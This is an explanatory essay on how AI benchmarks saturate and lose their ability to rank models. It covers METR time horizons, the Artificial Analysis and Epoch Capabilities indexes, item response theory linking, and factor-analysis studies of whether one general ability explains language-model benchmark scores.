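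A large fraction of the benchmarks moved quickly towards near-saturation. Many others never attracted wide use, which also makes a test uninformative. Scores on some benchmarks jumped after a long plateau, so a plateau is weak evidence that a benchmark has nothing left to measure. Researchers may have lost interest in it, or a new method may not have arrived yet. The study's data predate the chatbots and agents that most current benchmarks test.

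### METR's tasks and the hacking tests of 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to build a measure that would last longer. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The scale has no fixed maximum, but extending it requires someone to build longer tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less.

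In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon of any model would grow from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. By early March the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was roughly 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described the time-horizon benchmark as nearly saturated.

Extending the scale is expensive. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. By comparison, GPQA, a test of expert-level science questions, cost about a hundred thousand dollars, which surprised many academics in 2024.

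METR added longer tasks, and Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of task the best models can complete was still doubling about every 3.6 months. Their title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". One difficulty is that the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, as Faisal notes. Estimating how long a week-long task takes is far cheaper than paying several people to do it.

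The other difficulty is measuring work that nobody can check automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tests aren't saturated, but they are few and their grading relies on human judgement, so they are a poor way to measure how fast models are improving. METR's staff did, however, rate Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, after placing every model clearly below it a year earlier.

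Tests of hacking ability have gone out of date even faster. Many older ones set a narrow puzzle, such as a scripted break-in or a search for an old software bug. David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, told Axios that his firm's AI agents had beaten every public benchmark of this kind within four weeks, and that by late 2025 his team considered the tests "totally saturated" and "useless". Slater's firm sells AI-driven security testing, so he has a commercial interest in this view. His remarks were still awkward for the US government because, when Constantin reported them in July 2026, federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking the most advanced models.

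More realistic tests have also gone out of date quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. On 2 December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra models had beaten the hardest range the institute had built.

### Ranking, mastery and comparison over time

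Critics who call a benchmark out of date may mean any of three harms, and a benchmark can cause one without the others.

The plainest is that the test no longer ranks the best models. Suppose two models answer the same $n$ questions, and on a share $d$ of them exactly one of the two is right. To detect a gap of $\delta$ between their accuracies, a test needs a number of questions that grows roughly as

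$$n \propto \frac{d}{\delta^2}$$

Bowman and Dahl compare a rise from 80% to 81% with one from 98% to 98.1%. Both remove 5% of the remaining errors. They estimate that detecting the first takes a few thousand questions and detecting the second takes a hundred times as many, because the accuracy gap, $\delta$, is ten times smaller. That is probably too pessimistic. Two models that are both right 98% of the time can disagree on at most about 4% of the questions, so the disagreement rate, $d$, shrinks too. If it also falls tenfold, the test has to be only about ten times larger. Most benchmark builders would still struggle to produce tens of thousands of reliable questions.

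METR's scale had the same problem in March. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When scores double every 3.6 months, that range covers about 13 months of progress, so the measurement could hardly distinguish the model from its immediate predecessors or successors.

Benchmarks also do harm when people take a high score as proof of mastery. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* describes how the field came to treat GLUE and SuperGLUE as general markers of progress, which invited this mistake. Kiela and colleagues point to models that scored above 90% on two standard inference datasets but could not exceed 50% on the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, where guessing earns about 33%. The contrast overstates the models' weakness, since people wrote the Adversarial NLI examples specifically to fool earlier models. But other people could check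 the answers and agree on them, so the low scores are hard to reconcile with human-level reading.

The same gap appears in current models. OpenAI acknowledged in November 2026 that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original set. Faisal also cites a comparison by the investor Ramez Naam, based on data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At an 80% success rate, models could handle real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, whereas estimates from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. The exact ratios are unreliable because the companies' tasks differ from METR's and Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure, but differences in method are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

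Replacing a saturated benchmark makes it possible to rank models again, but scores from different years no longer share a scale. BERT scored 80.2 on GLUE and 69.0 on SuperGLUE, though its ability in English was unchanged. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, observes that there is no obvious way to compare scores across benchmarks over long periods. Keeping some old tasks in the new suite provides a partial link, but those tasks will eventually saturate too. The inference task RTE is in both suites, and the best accuracy on it rose from about 56% at GLUE's launch to 86.3% in mid-2019.

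METR measures tasks by how long they take humans, which is meant to let models from different years be compared in the same unit. This measure is more reliable for the trend than for individual models. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the models' time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

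A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people does not always make it harder for models by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for models than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

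### Is a passed test a failed test?

Defenders of fixed benchmarks can reply that a test has served its purpose once models pass it, and that its short life reflects fast progress rather than a flaw in the test. When GLUE appeared, its builders thought that solving it was beyond the transfer-learning methods of the time, which carry knowledge from one task to another. A year later, such methods had solved most of it, and researchers had learned something new about them. Similarly, Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov did not expose a flaw in chess matches as a test of whether a computer could beat the world champion.

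The reply is right about speed, but it holds only if the test is valid. Bowman and Dahl argue that a clear improvement on a valid benchmark should carry over to any other reasonable test of the same task in the same kind of text. GLUE's record on this is mixed. As its scores rose, models also improved on some parts of its separate diagnostic set, such as double negation, but other parts stayed hard and a few, such as sentences built around "or", misled them. So the gains were real but narrower than the label "general language understanding" implied. Bowman and Dahl see this as a reason to build better fixed tests, with more and sounder questions, and they reject the idea that a test must keep changing to be useful.

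There is a stronger case that a cyber range is a valid test, because breaking into a realistic network is close to the ability that worries governments. When a model beats a range, the result is important enough to justify the range's cost. But it only establishes a minimum for the model's ability. An institute that wants to know whether a model is too dangerous to release also needs some idea of the maximum, and a range the model has already beaten can't show what harder networks the model could break into.

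## The case for keeping a single broad score

Many decisions require picking one model, and a broad score helps with that. A company that wants a single assistant for all its staff can't test thirty models on every kind of work they do, so it starts with a ranking. Benchmarks in computing began as a way for buyers to choose computers, and researchers later used them to compare algorithms, according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, a paper that sharply criticizes broad scores. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* says developers and corporate buyers closely follow Artificial Analysis's rankings.

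*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces machine learning benchmarks back to government decisions about which research to fund. In 1987 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency ran its first speech-to-text benchmark, and the most advanced AI systems did no better than simple statistical methods. That result helped cause a long period of little interest or funding, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). AI companies also use broad scores to monitor risk. Anthropic's risk evaluations for its model Claude Mythos Preview used one to track how fast capabilities were growing, as hugobowne notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

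There is a statistical argument too. Small slices give noisy results, and larger tests reduce the noise. For a model whose true accuracy is 80%, the standard error is eight points on 25 questions and 0.8 on 2,500. The same thing happens when a suite averages its tests. If each of $J$ tests has an error of $s$ points and the errors are independent, then

$$\text{error of the mean} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{J}}$$

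If nine tests each have an independent error of three points, their average has an error of one point. The average is therefore more precise than any of the detailed results that critics ask for. But averaging reduces only independent errors. If a model loses marks on all nine tests because it formats its answers badly, its average falls by as much as its typical test score.

### Hardt's defence of rankings

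In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, defends benchmarks while accepting most of the criticism of them. He lists the usual charges: fixed tests narrow research, competition encourages gaming, and scores give a skewed picture of what models can do, especially compared with people. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and is interested in why the mistake worked.

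In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt argues that benchmarks put models in the right order even when the scores themselves are misleading. His evidence comes mainly from image recognition. In the 2010s researchers competed on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and often tried out ideas first on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in only ten classes. Popular models rank in largely the same order on both. Researchers then built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. Accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets.

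Errors in a test's official answers can lower models' scores without changing their ranking. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a random 10% of the official answers are wrong. A model that is truly right 90% of the time will score 82%, because it loses marks on some correct answers and gains a few on wrong ones. A model that is truly right 80% of the time will score 74%, so it still ranks below the first.

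*Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, concludes from such results that when annotators are unreliable, a benchmark builder does best to collect one label per question and spend the money saved on more questions. This depends on the labeling mistakes not favoring any model. If the wrong official answers happen to match those one model tends to give, that model can score higher than a better one.

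### How well the defence carries over to language models

Hardt himself doubts that the ImageNot result carries over completely to language models. The model designs in that experiment all learned from the same pictures, while language models learn from different and mostly undisclosed collections of text. A weaker model can score higher because its training data contained more material like the test. Hardt proposes fine-tuning every model (training it a little further) on the same task-specific data before testing, so that all are equally prepared. Outsiders cannot easily do this with a closed model unless its developer offers fine-tuning. Suites of many tasks have another weakness, since adding weak models to the rankings of a popular suite can change the order of the top models.

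Grading is also becoming harder. Many benchmarks now use language models as judges, and these judges tend to give their own answers higher scores. Researchers can correct for this with a sample of human labels. But once the models under test are at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

Recent results on current models mostly support Hardt's distinction between order and level. *K-Bench* (2026) tested nine models on real requests to scientific agents (models that carry out multi-step work with software tools) and had three AI judges score 1,602 runs. The judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, with an agreement of 0.955 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but they differed on how good the work was. Two judges scored two models above 8, the mark for one of the grades in the scoring guide. The third, GPT-5.6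 Sol, gave no model, including itself, an average above 7.90. The agreement on order is weaker evidence if all three judges tend to give higher scores to the same style of answer.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) formally distinguishes two kinds of reliability across nine agent benchmarks. Relative reliability measures how well models keep their order when test conditions change, and absolute reliability measures how well they keep their scores. Absolute reliability can't exceed relative reliability by definition, because it also counts changes that raise or lower every model together. On several of the benchmarks, adding tasks widened the gap, making the ranking more reliable while absolute reliability stayed near zero. Such a test is much more useful to a buyer choosing the better of two models than to a regulator setting a fixed pass mark.

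Researchers can also infer how models would rank on a test without running it. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) hid part of a table of benchmark scores and predicted the hidden scores from the rest. The predictions gave the right order 92.1% of the time for models at least five points apart on a benchmark, but closer pairs were harder to rank.

Other comparisons go against Hardt. Two cybersecurity suites, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, both test how well models rate the severity of software vulnerabilities and identify attackers. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found that they rank the same ten models quite differently. The rank correlations were 0.29 and 0.24, so, ignoring ties, the suites put only about 63% of model pairs in the same order, compared with the 50% expected by chance. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compared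 two leaderboards for making code run faster. They ordered nine of 28 pairs of systems differently, and one system's rank differed by five places.

In both cases the benchmarks scored answers by different rules. The cybersecurity suites, for example, differ in how they treat alternative names for the same attacker. But scoring rules explained only part of the disagreement between the coding leaderboards. So benchmarks on the same subject can still rank models differently. Hardt's claim is most reliable when models are several points apart, and a lead of one or two points on one suite may disappear on another.

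Even a perfect ranking of models doesn't show how fast they are improving. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used benchmark scores to adjust the price of AI services for quality, and estimated that prices were falling by 0.73 log points a year, or about half. Zhu then removed the benchmarks suspected of contamination. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.998 with the original, but the estimated rate of price decline changed by 0.49 log points, which is two thirds of the original estimate. The estimate changed so much because it depends on the distances between models, not just their order.

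### What happens when the index replaces its tests

Artificial Analysis replaces saturated tests in its Intelligence Index with harder ones, so scores from before and after a change aren't comparable. The move from GLUE to SuperGLUE caused the same problem.

| Version | Date | Main changes | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | September 2025 | Added two tests of agents | 73 |
| 4.0 | January 2026 | Replaced three older tests, including MMLU-Pro | 50 |
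| 4.1 | June 2026 | Dropped IFBench as saturated, upgraded three tests | 60 |
| 4.1.1 | August 2026 | Newer AI graders | 63 |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | Two new tests, three replaced by harder or cleaner versions | 58 |

When version 4.0 came out, the news site The Decoder reported the fall from 73 to 50, which happened because the questions got harder. The drop from 63 to 58 happened for a similar reason. Four more versions, two of them minor, followed in September 2026. Before the first of these, Artificial Analysis (2026) had held back changes to keep the index stable during a run of major model launches, but then decided the changes could not wait for version 5. Artificial Analysis removed the science test GPQA Diamond because it was saturated.

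Judging by Artificial Analysis's version history, none of the ten tests in the January version remained unchanged in the October version, though four remained in revised form. One of these, the physics test CritPt, is an example of how a revision lowers scores. Its second edition has 70 questions, but the index leaves out 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61% on the other 40. If it also solves those 30 every time, its score on the full set is about 78%, so leaving them out lowers its score by about 17 points.

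Readers who compare scores from different versions of a benchmark can easily draw the wrong conclusion. Artificial Analysis announced in *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) that six companies had a model above 50 in July. In October, only Anthropic and OpenAI did, although the other four had not got worse at building models.

The gap between open and closed models is harder to interpret, because the total scores don't show why it grew. In version 4.3 the best open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the leader by three points. Artificial Analysis reports a gap of 12 points in version 5, counting as open-weight a model whose maker had not yet released the weights. Harder questions may have revealed a difference that the older, easier tests missed. Version 5 also relies more on private questions, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight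 models tune them more aggressively to known benchmarks. Or the new tests may favour work that closed models do well.

In *The AI progress number*, the blogger datamager calls these resets a "necessary evil" and compares them with the SAT, the American university entrance exam. The SAT's questions change every year, but scores from 2015 and 2025 are comparable because its makers estimate how hard each question is and allow for the difficulty. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index with version 5 to track models on one continuous scale. Epoch AI had already built such a scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and its method is public.

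### How the Epoch Capabilities Index links old and new tests

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which adapts item response theory, a family of models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. These models usually use answers to individual questions. Those answers are unavailable for many benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues treated each benchmark as one question.

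The data form a table of existing results, with a row for each AI model and a column for each benchmark. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the table was empty. The study included only models with results on at least four benchmarks.

Epoch AI first rescales each benchmark so that guessing scores 0 and the best achievable result scores 1. The best achievable result can be well below 100%. In the first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, 43% of the questions in the first three tiers had errors, so a raw score of 40% on those tiers would count as about 0.7.

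The method then assumes that each model has one ability, $C_m$, and each benchmark has a difficulty, $D_b$, and a slope, $\alpha_b$. They determine the expected score:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Scores are close to zero far below that point and close to 100% far above it. The slope sets how quickly scores rise in between, and it is shallower for a benchmark whose questions vary widely in difficulty.

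The curve explains why a saturated test can hide a large difference. Take a slope of 1 and two models, one of ability 4 and one of ability 5:

| | Test of difficulty 0 | Test of difficulty 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Model of ability 4 | 98.2% | 50.0% |
| Model of ability 5 | 99.3% | 73.1% |
| Gap | 1.1 points | 23.1 points |

The two models differ in ability by the same amount in both columns. If their errors are independent, the expected gap between their scores reaches twice its standard error after about 760 questions on the easy test and about 34 on the harder one.

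An old test and a new one can be put on the same scale if some models took both. Suppose, again with slopes of 1, that model A scores 50% on an old test of difficulty 0, so its ability is 0. Model B scores 88.1% on that test, so its ability is 2. Model B then scores 26.9% on a new test, so the new test's difficulty is 3. A later model, C, takes only the new test and scores 50%, so its ability is 3. Models A and C never answered the same questions, but B's scores on both tests make it possible to calculate that C's ability is three units higher than A's.

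Without a shared model like B, the link would fail, because adding ten units to both the new test's difficulty and C's ability would leave the predicted scores unchanged. One shared model isn't enough in practice, because the slopes are unknown and every score has some error. A computer therefore adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, which takes a few seconds. It minimizes the squared error between the predicted and real scores, plus a small penalty that discourages extreme values.

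The fit leaves the zero point and the size of a unit open, much as a temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Ho and colleagues fixed both by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of working out what a pronoun refers to, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the public index, which has no maximum score, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

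In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous record, set by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it later that month. A score of 174 means little alone, but it is 24 points above GPT-5's score, a larger gap than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Small leads are less reliable because each score is uncertain. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 154, for example, had a confidence interval of 151.5 to 158.4.

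### What the common scale adds, and where it can mislead

SuperGLUE and BIG-Bench Hard can no longer separate the best models, but the ECI still uses both because they show how far apart earlier models were. The index can therefore cover a period in which its component benchmarks saturated one after another.

A long series of broad scores let Epoch AI check whether progress had sped up. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it reports that the best score rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. Governments that worry about AI speeding up its own development would want to detect a change like that early. In simulations with moderate noise, Ho and colleagues detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but they also found false alarms in 38% of simulations in which nothing had changed. The 2024 acceleration is more credible than that figure suggests,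 because growth in METR's time horizons also sped up that year, though by less.

Ho and colleagues also checked the scale against METR's time horizons. They fitted a line from estimated ability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models, then tested it on the rest. Ability explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. Six benchmarks did better than the combined scale, but each had results for at most 13 models, and high figures are easier to get with so few. The check is useful, but it compares one broad measure with another. METR's tasks are also mostly software, so the result is little evidence of whether the scale predicts success at, say, legal work.

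The gaps between models' scores depend on which benchmarks are included. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* kept Epoch's two fixed points, 130 and 150, but used more benchmarks, dropped eight that people find easy, and treated each effort setting of a model as a separate model. Its scores for other models differed from Epoch's. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. The newest, hardest tests probably look harder than they are, because few models have scored well on them yet.

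Epoch AI refits everything when new results arrive, so the scores of old models can shift slightly. datamager's index avoids this by freezing each model's score once it is published, so adding new benchmarks doesn't change old scores. However, any mistake in an early score also stays in the series permanently.

Forecasters also can't use a common scale to predict which tests an index will keep. In mid-2026 datamager used such a scale to forecast when each test in the Artificial Analysis index would saturate, and expected two, SciCode and 𝜏³-Banking, not to saturate until after 2028. Artificial Analysis had removed both by the end of October.

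An index like this can remain useful for longer than its component tests, but it doesn't show what a model gets wrong. The formula gives each model a single ability score, so it predicts the same results for any two models with the same score. Ho and colleagues found that such models often perform differently. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and some did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI now publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which can show, for instance, that a model with a general score of 155 performs in mathematics like a typical model with a score of 160.

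The Artificial Analysis total hides large differences between categories. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 overall, combining scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science.

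## Whether one general ability explains most benchmark results

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single ability score, which makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The museum argument against GLUE did not settle whether they do. Psychologists have studied the same question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who scored well on one mental test tended to score well on quite different ones. Researchers now apply Spearman's methods to language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test.

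### Correlations, components and factors

Epoch AI compared about 15 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. A rank correlation measures how closely two benchmarks agree on the order of the models. It runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order), and a value near 0 means that a model's rank on one benchmark is little help in predicting its rank on the other. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.73 put about 77% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The median was only a little higher for benchmarks of the same type (0.79), such as two coding benchmarks, than for benchmarks of different types (0.68).

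Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much as possible of the variance, a measure of how much models differ. That sum is the first principal component. If $K$ benchmarks all correlate with one another at $r$, the best weighting is a plain average, and its share of the variance is

$$r + \frac{1-r}{K}$$

If twelve benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.73, the first principal component explains 75% of the variance in their standardized scores. It still explains 25% for four benchmarks with no correlation, so a percentage from a small set of benchmarks is weaker evidence of a general ability than it appears.

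Factor analysis separates what a benchmark has in common with the others from what is peculiar to it. In the simplest version, model $i$'s score on benchmark $j$, after rescaling, is

$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $g_i$ is model $i$'s position on a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation between models across many benchmarks. The loading $\lambda_j$ measures how strongly benchmark $j$ depends on that factor, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else that affects the score, including luck. The squared loading is the share of the benchmark's variance that the factor explains, so a loading of 0.9 means 81% and one of 0.6 means 36%.

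In the example of twelve benchmarks, the factor explains 73% of the total variance and the component explains 75%. The component's share is slightly higher because it also includes some of the variance specific to each benchmark. Some studies instead report the factor's share of the common variance, which excludes benchmark-specific variance from the total as well. Percentages from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

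### From three factors to one

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), an early study, found three abilities instead of one. It applied factor analysis to HELM results for 29 models on 27 tasks. The team interpreted the factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, which here means predicting the next word of a text. However, 29 models are very few for estimating how strongly each task relates to each of three factors, and the team called the fit "somewhat poor". It was 0.70 on a common index where 1 is perfect and 0.95 is a usual threshold. A second analysis, using a method better suited to small samples, produced broadly the same three groups. But comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51, so a general factor could still underlie them.

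Ilić and Gignac (2023) studied far more models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* and found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance in test scores. In people, a general factor usually explains 40% to 50%. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tests. Nine of their twelve tests consist of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, and three of those nine correlate with one another at 0.98 or more. They acknowledge that the tests cover a narrow range of abilities and include nothing on spatial ability. They also point out that long tests raise correlations by making scores more reliable, and that machines can take very long tests without getting tired. The mean correlation was 0.63 among the six shortest tests and 0.73 among all twelve.

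The general factor persists with newer models and harder benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one factor in scores from Artificial Analysis, with a loading above 0.76 on every benchmark, though a loading of 0.76 leaves 42% of a benchmark's variance unexplained. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used later results from the same firm, including four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work. Those four correlated with academic tests almost as strongly as with one another. The highest figure comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which used five well-known benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding.

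*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, gives the lowest estimate of how much of the results a single dimension explains, about half. Its benchmarks are unusually varied and include operating a computer, understanding videos and playing the factory-building game Factorio. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimated each missing score from five similar cases. This may have hidden some of the models' peculiarities, since such an estimate can't reflect a weakness that the similar cases lack.

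| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors: 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor: 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with 8 or more scores | Those from 2023 or later | First component: about 50% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor: 75% |
| Zhu | 96, counting effort settings separately | 12 | First component: 79% |
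| Krakauer, all periods | 19 | 5 | First component: 90% |
| Krakauer, from September 2024 | 4 | 4 | First component: 64% |

The number of factors also depends on the rule for counting them. A strict rule counts a component as a factor only if it explains more variance than a component from random data of the same size would. In Zhu's data, the second component explained 0.91 times the variance of a single benchmark, well below the 1.57 times that random data could reach, so only the first component counted as a factor.

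Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, used a looser rule on 60 models and 44 tasks and kept eight factors, including ones they named long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning. Two models with nearly equal ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, had clearly different profiles on the eight factors. But the plain average of task scores predicted Arena ratings better than the average of the eight factors did, with correlations of about 0.86 and 0.73 respectively across 13 models.

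### How much of the agreement comes from release dates

Epoch AI warns that its 0.73 figure is partly a result of comparing models released years apart. METR's time-horizon results, for example, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank Claude Opus 4.5 above GPT-2 XL. Some pairs of benchmarks also had as few as five models in common.

Combining several generations of models can greatly inflate the correlation between test scores. Suppose three generations average 30, 50 and 70 on both a law test and a physics test. Within each generation, scores vary around the average by about five points, and law and physics scores are uncorrelated. Across all three generations together, the correlation is 0.91.

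Removing the trend over time lowers the real figures, but much less than in this example. Krakauer subtracted a straight-line trend from each of the five benchmarks, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the dominant factor. Adjusting for release date cut that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range included no fall at all.

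Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025) argues in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, that the dominant factor in such studies largely reflects size. According to Zhu, correcting for size lowered the mean correlation in Kearns's data from 0.64 to 0.48.

Later and larger models are often better at many things, and the adjustment removes that improvement too, so the adjusted figures aren't simply the true ones. Someone measuring progress since 2020 needs the unadjusted data, while a buyer choosing between two models released in the same month should expect the weaker agreement found in the adjusted figures.

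Krakauer's title refers to a fall in the general factor's strength, which is the least secure result in the table. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among four models released from September 2024. Krakauer connects the drop to the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. But with only four models, the first component would explain roughly 60% of the variance on average even if the four benchmarks were unrelated, so the 64% figure is very weak evidence that the general factor weakened. Krakauer acknowledges that the group is too small to confirm a change. With the earlier and later models combined, the first component still explained 93% of the variance on the same benchmarks.

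Krakauer also examined what remained of the five benchmark scores after removing the general factor. Two pairs were still positively correlated: competition mathematics with expert-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with short programming problems (0.53). Most other pairs were negatively correlated, which Krakauer takes as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. However, the method itself would produce much of this pattern. The general factor is nearly an equal average of the five benchmarks, so removing it leaves scores that sum to about zero for each model. Their correlations would average about −0.25 even if only noise remained, and Krakauer's averaged −0.24. The two positive pairs are better evidence of separate skills, although they are based on only 19 models.

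### Epoch AI's "deep" and "contingent" worlds

A strong general factor means that benchmark scores rise together, but it doesn't explain why. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, each of which takes separate work to improve. Developers improve all of them because customers want them all, so benchmark scores look much the same as in the deep world.

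Progress in AI has looked narrow in some cases and general in others. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was better than any human player but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and overtook specialised programs on many language tasks at once.

Epoch AI found a small piece of evidence for the contingent world in the second component of its analysis. Models that scored high on this component did better at agent tasks, such as operating computers, than their general level predicted, and worse at vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The component is only borderline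 significant, and the top-scoring Claude models date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may differ.

The results of Burnell and colleagues also fit poorly with the strict view that language models differ in only one general ability. Models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50). If developers could only raise or lower one ability, the same kind of training would not be associated with gains in one area and losses in another. These are correlations among 29 models, though, and few users want a model to predict ordinary text.

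*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) gives a reason to expect a single general ability. Language models all begin by learning to predict Internet text, and the paper hypothesizes that this shared objective may outweigh whatever training follows. It checks the hypothesis on five MMLU subjects, which is an easy test because all five come from the same multiple-choice exam.

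Epoch AI proposes a harder test. Researchers would find a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no model has been trained on, then check whether its scores correlate with the general dimension. A high correlation would favour the deep world. The test is difficult because outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks on which the top models do badly attract more attention, which would make the contingent world look more likely than it is.

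Haznitrama and colleagues came fairly close to running this test when they adapted three psychological tests for language models. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with an average of standard benchmarks, as one would expect if one general ability explained most results. But one part, in which the model picks the missing piece of a grid of shapes, correlated with that average at only 0.09. Because the study covered just ten models, the true correlation for the shape puzzles could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The shapes also come from an existing research dataset, which some models may have trained on.

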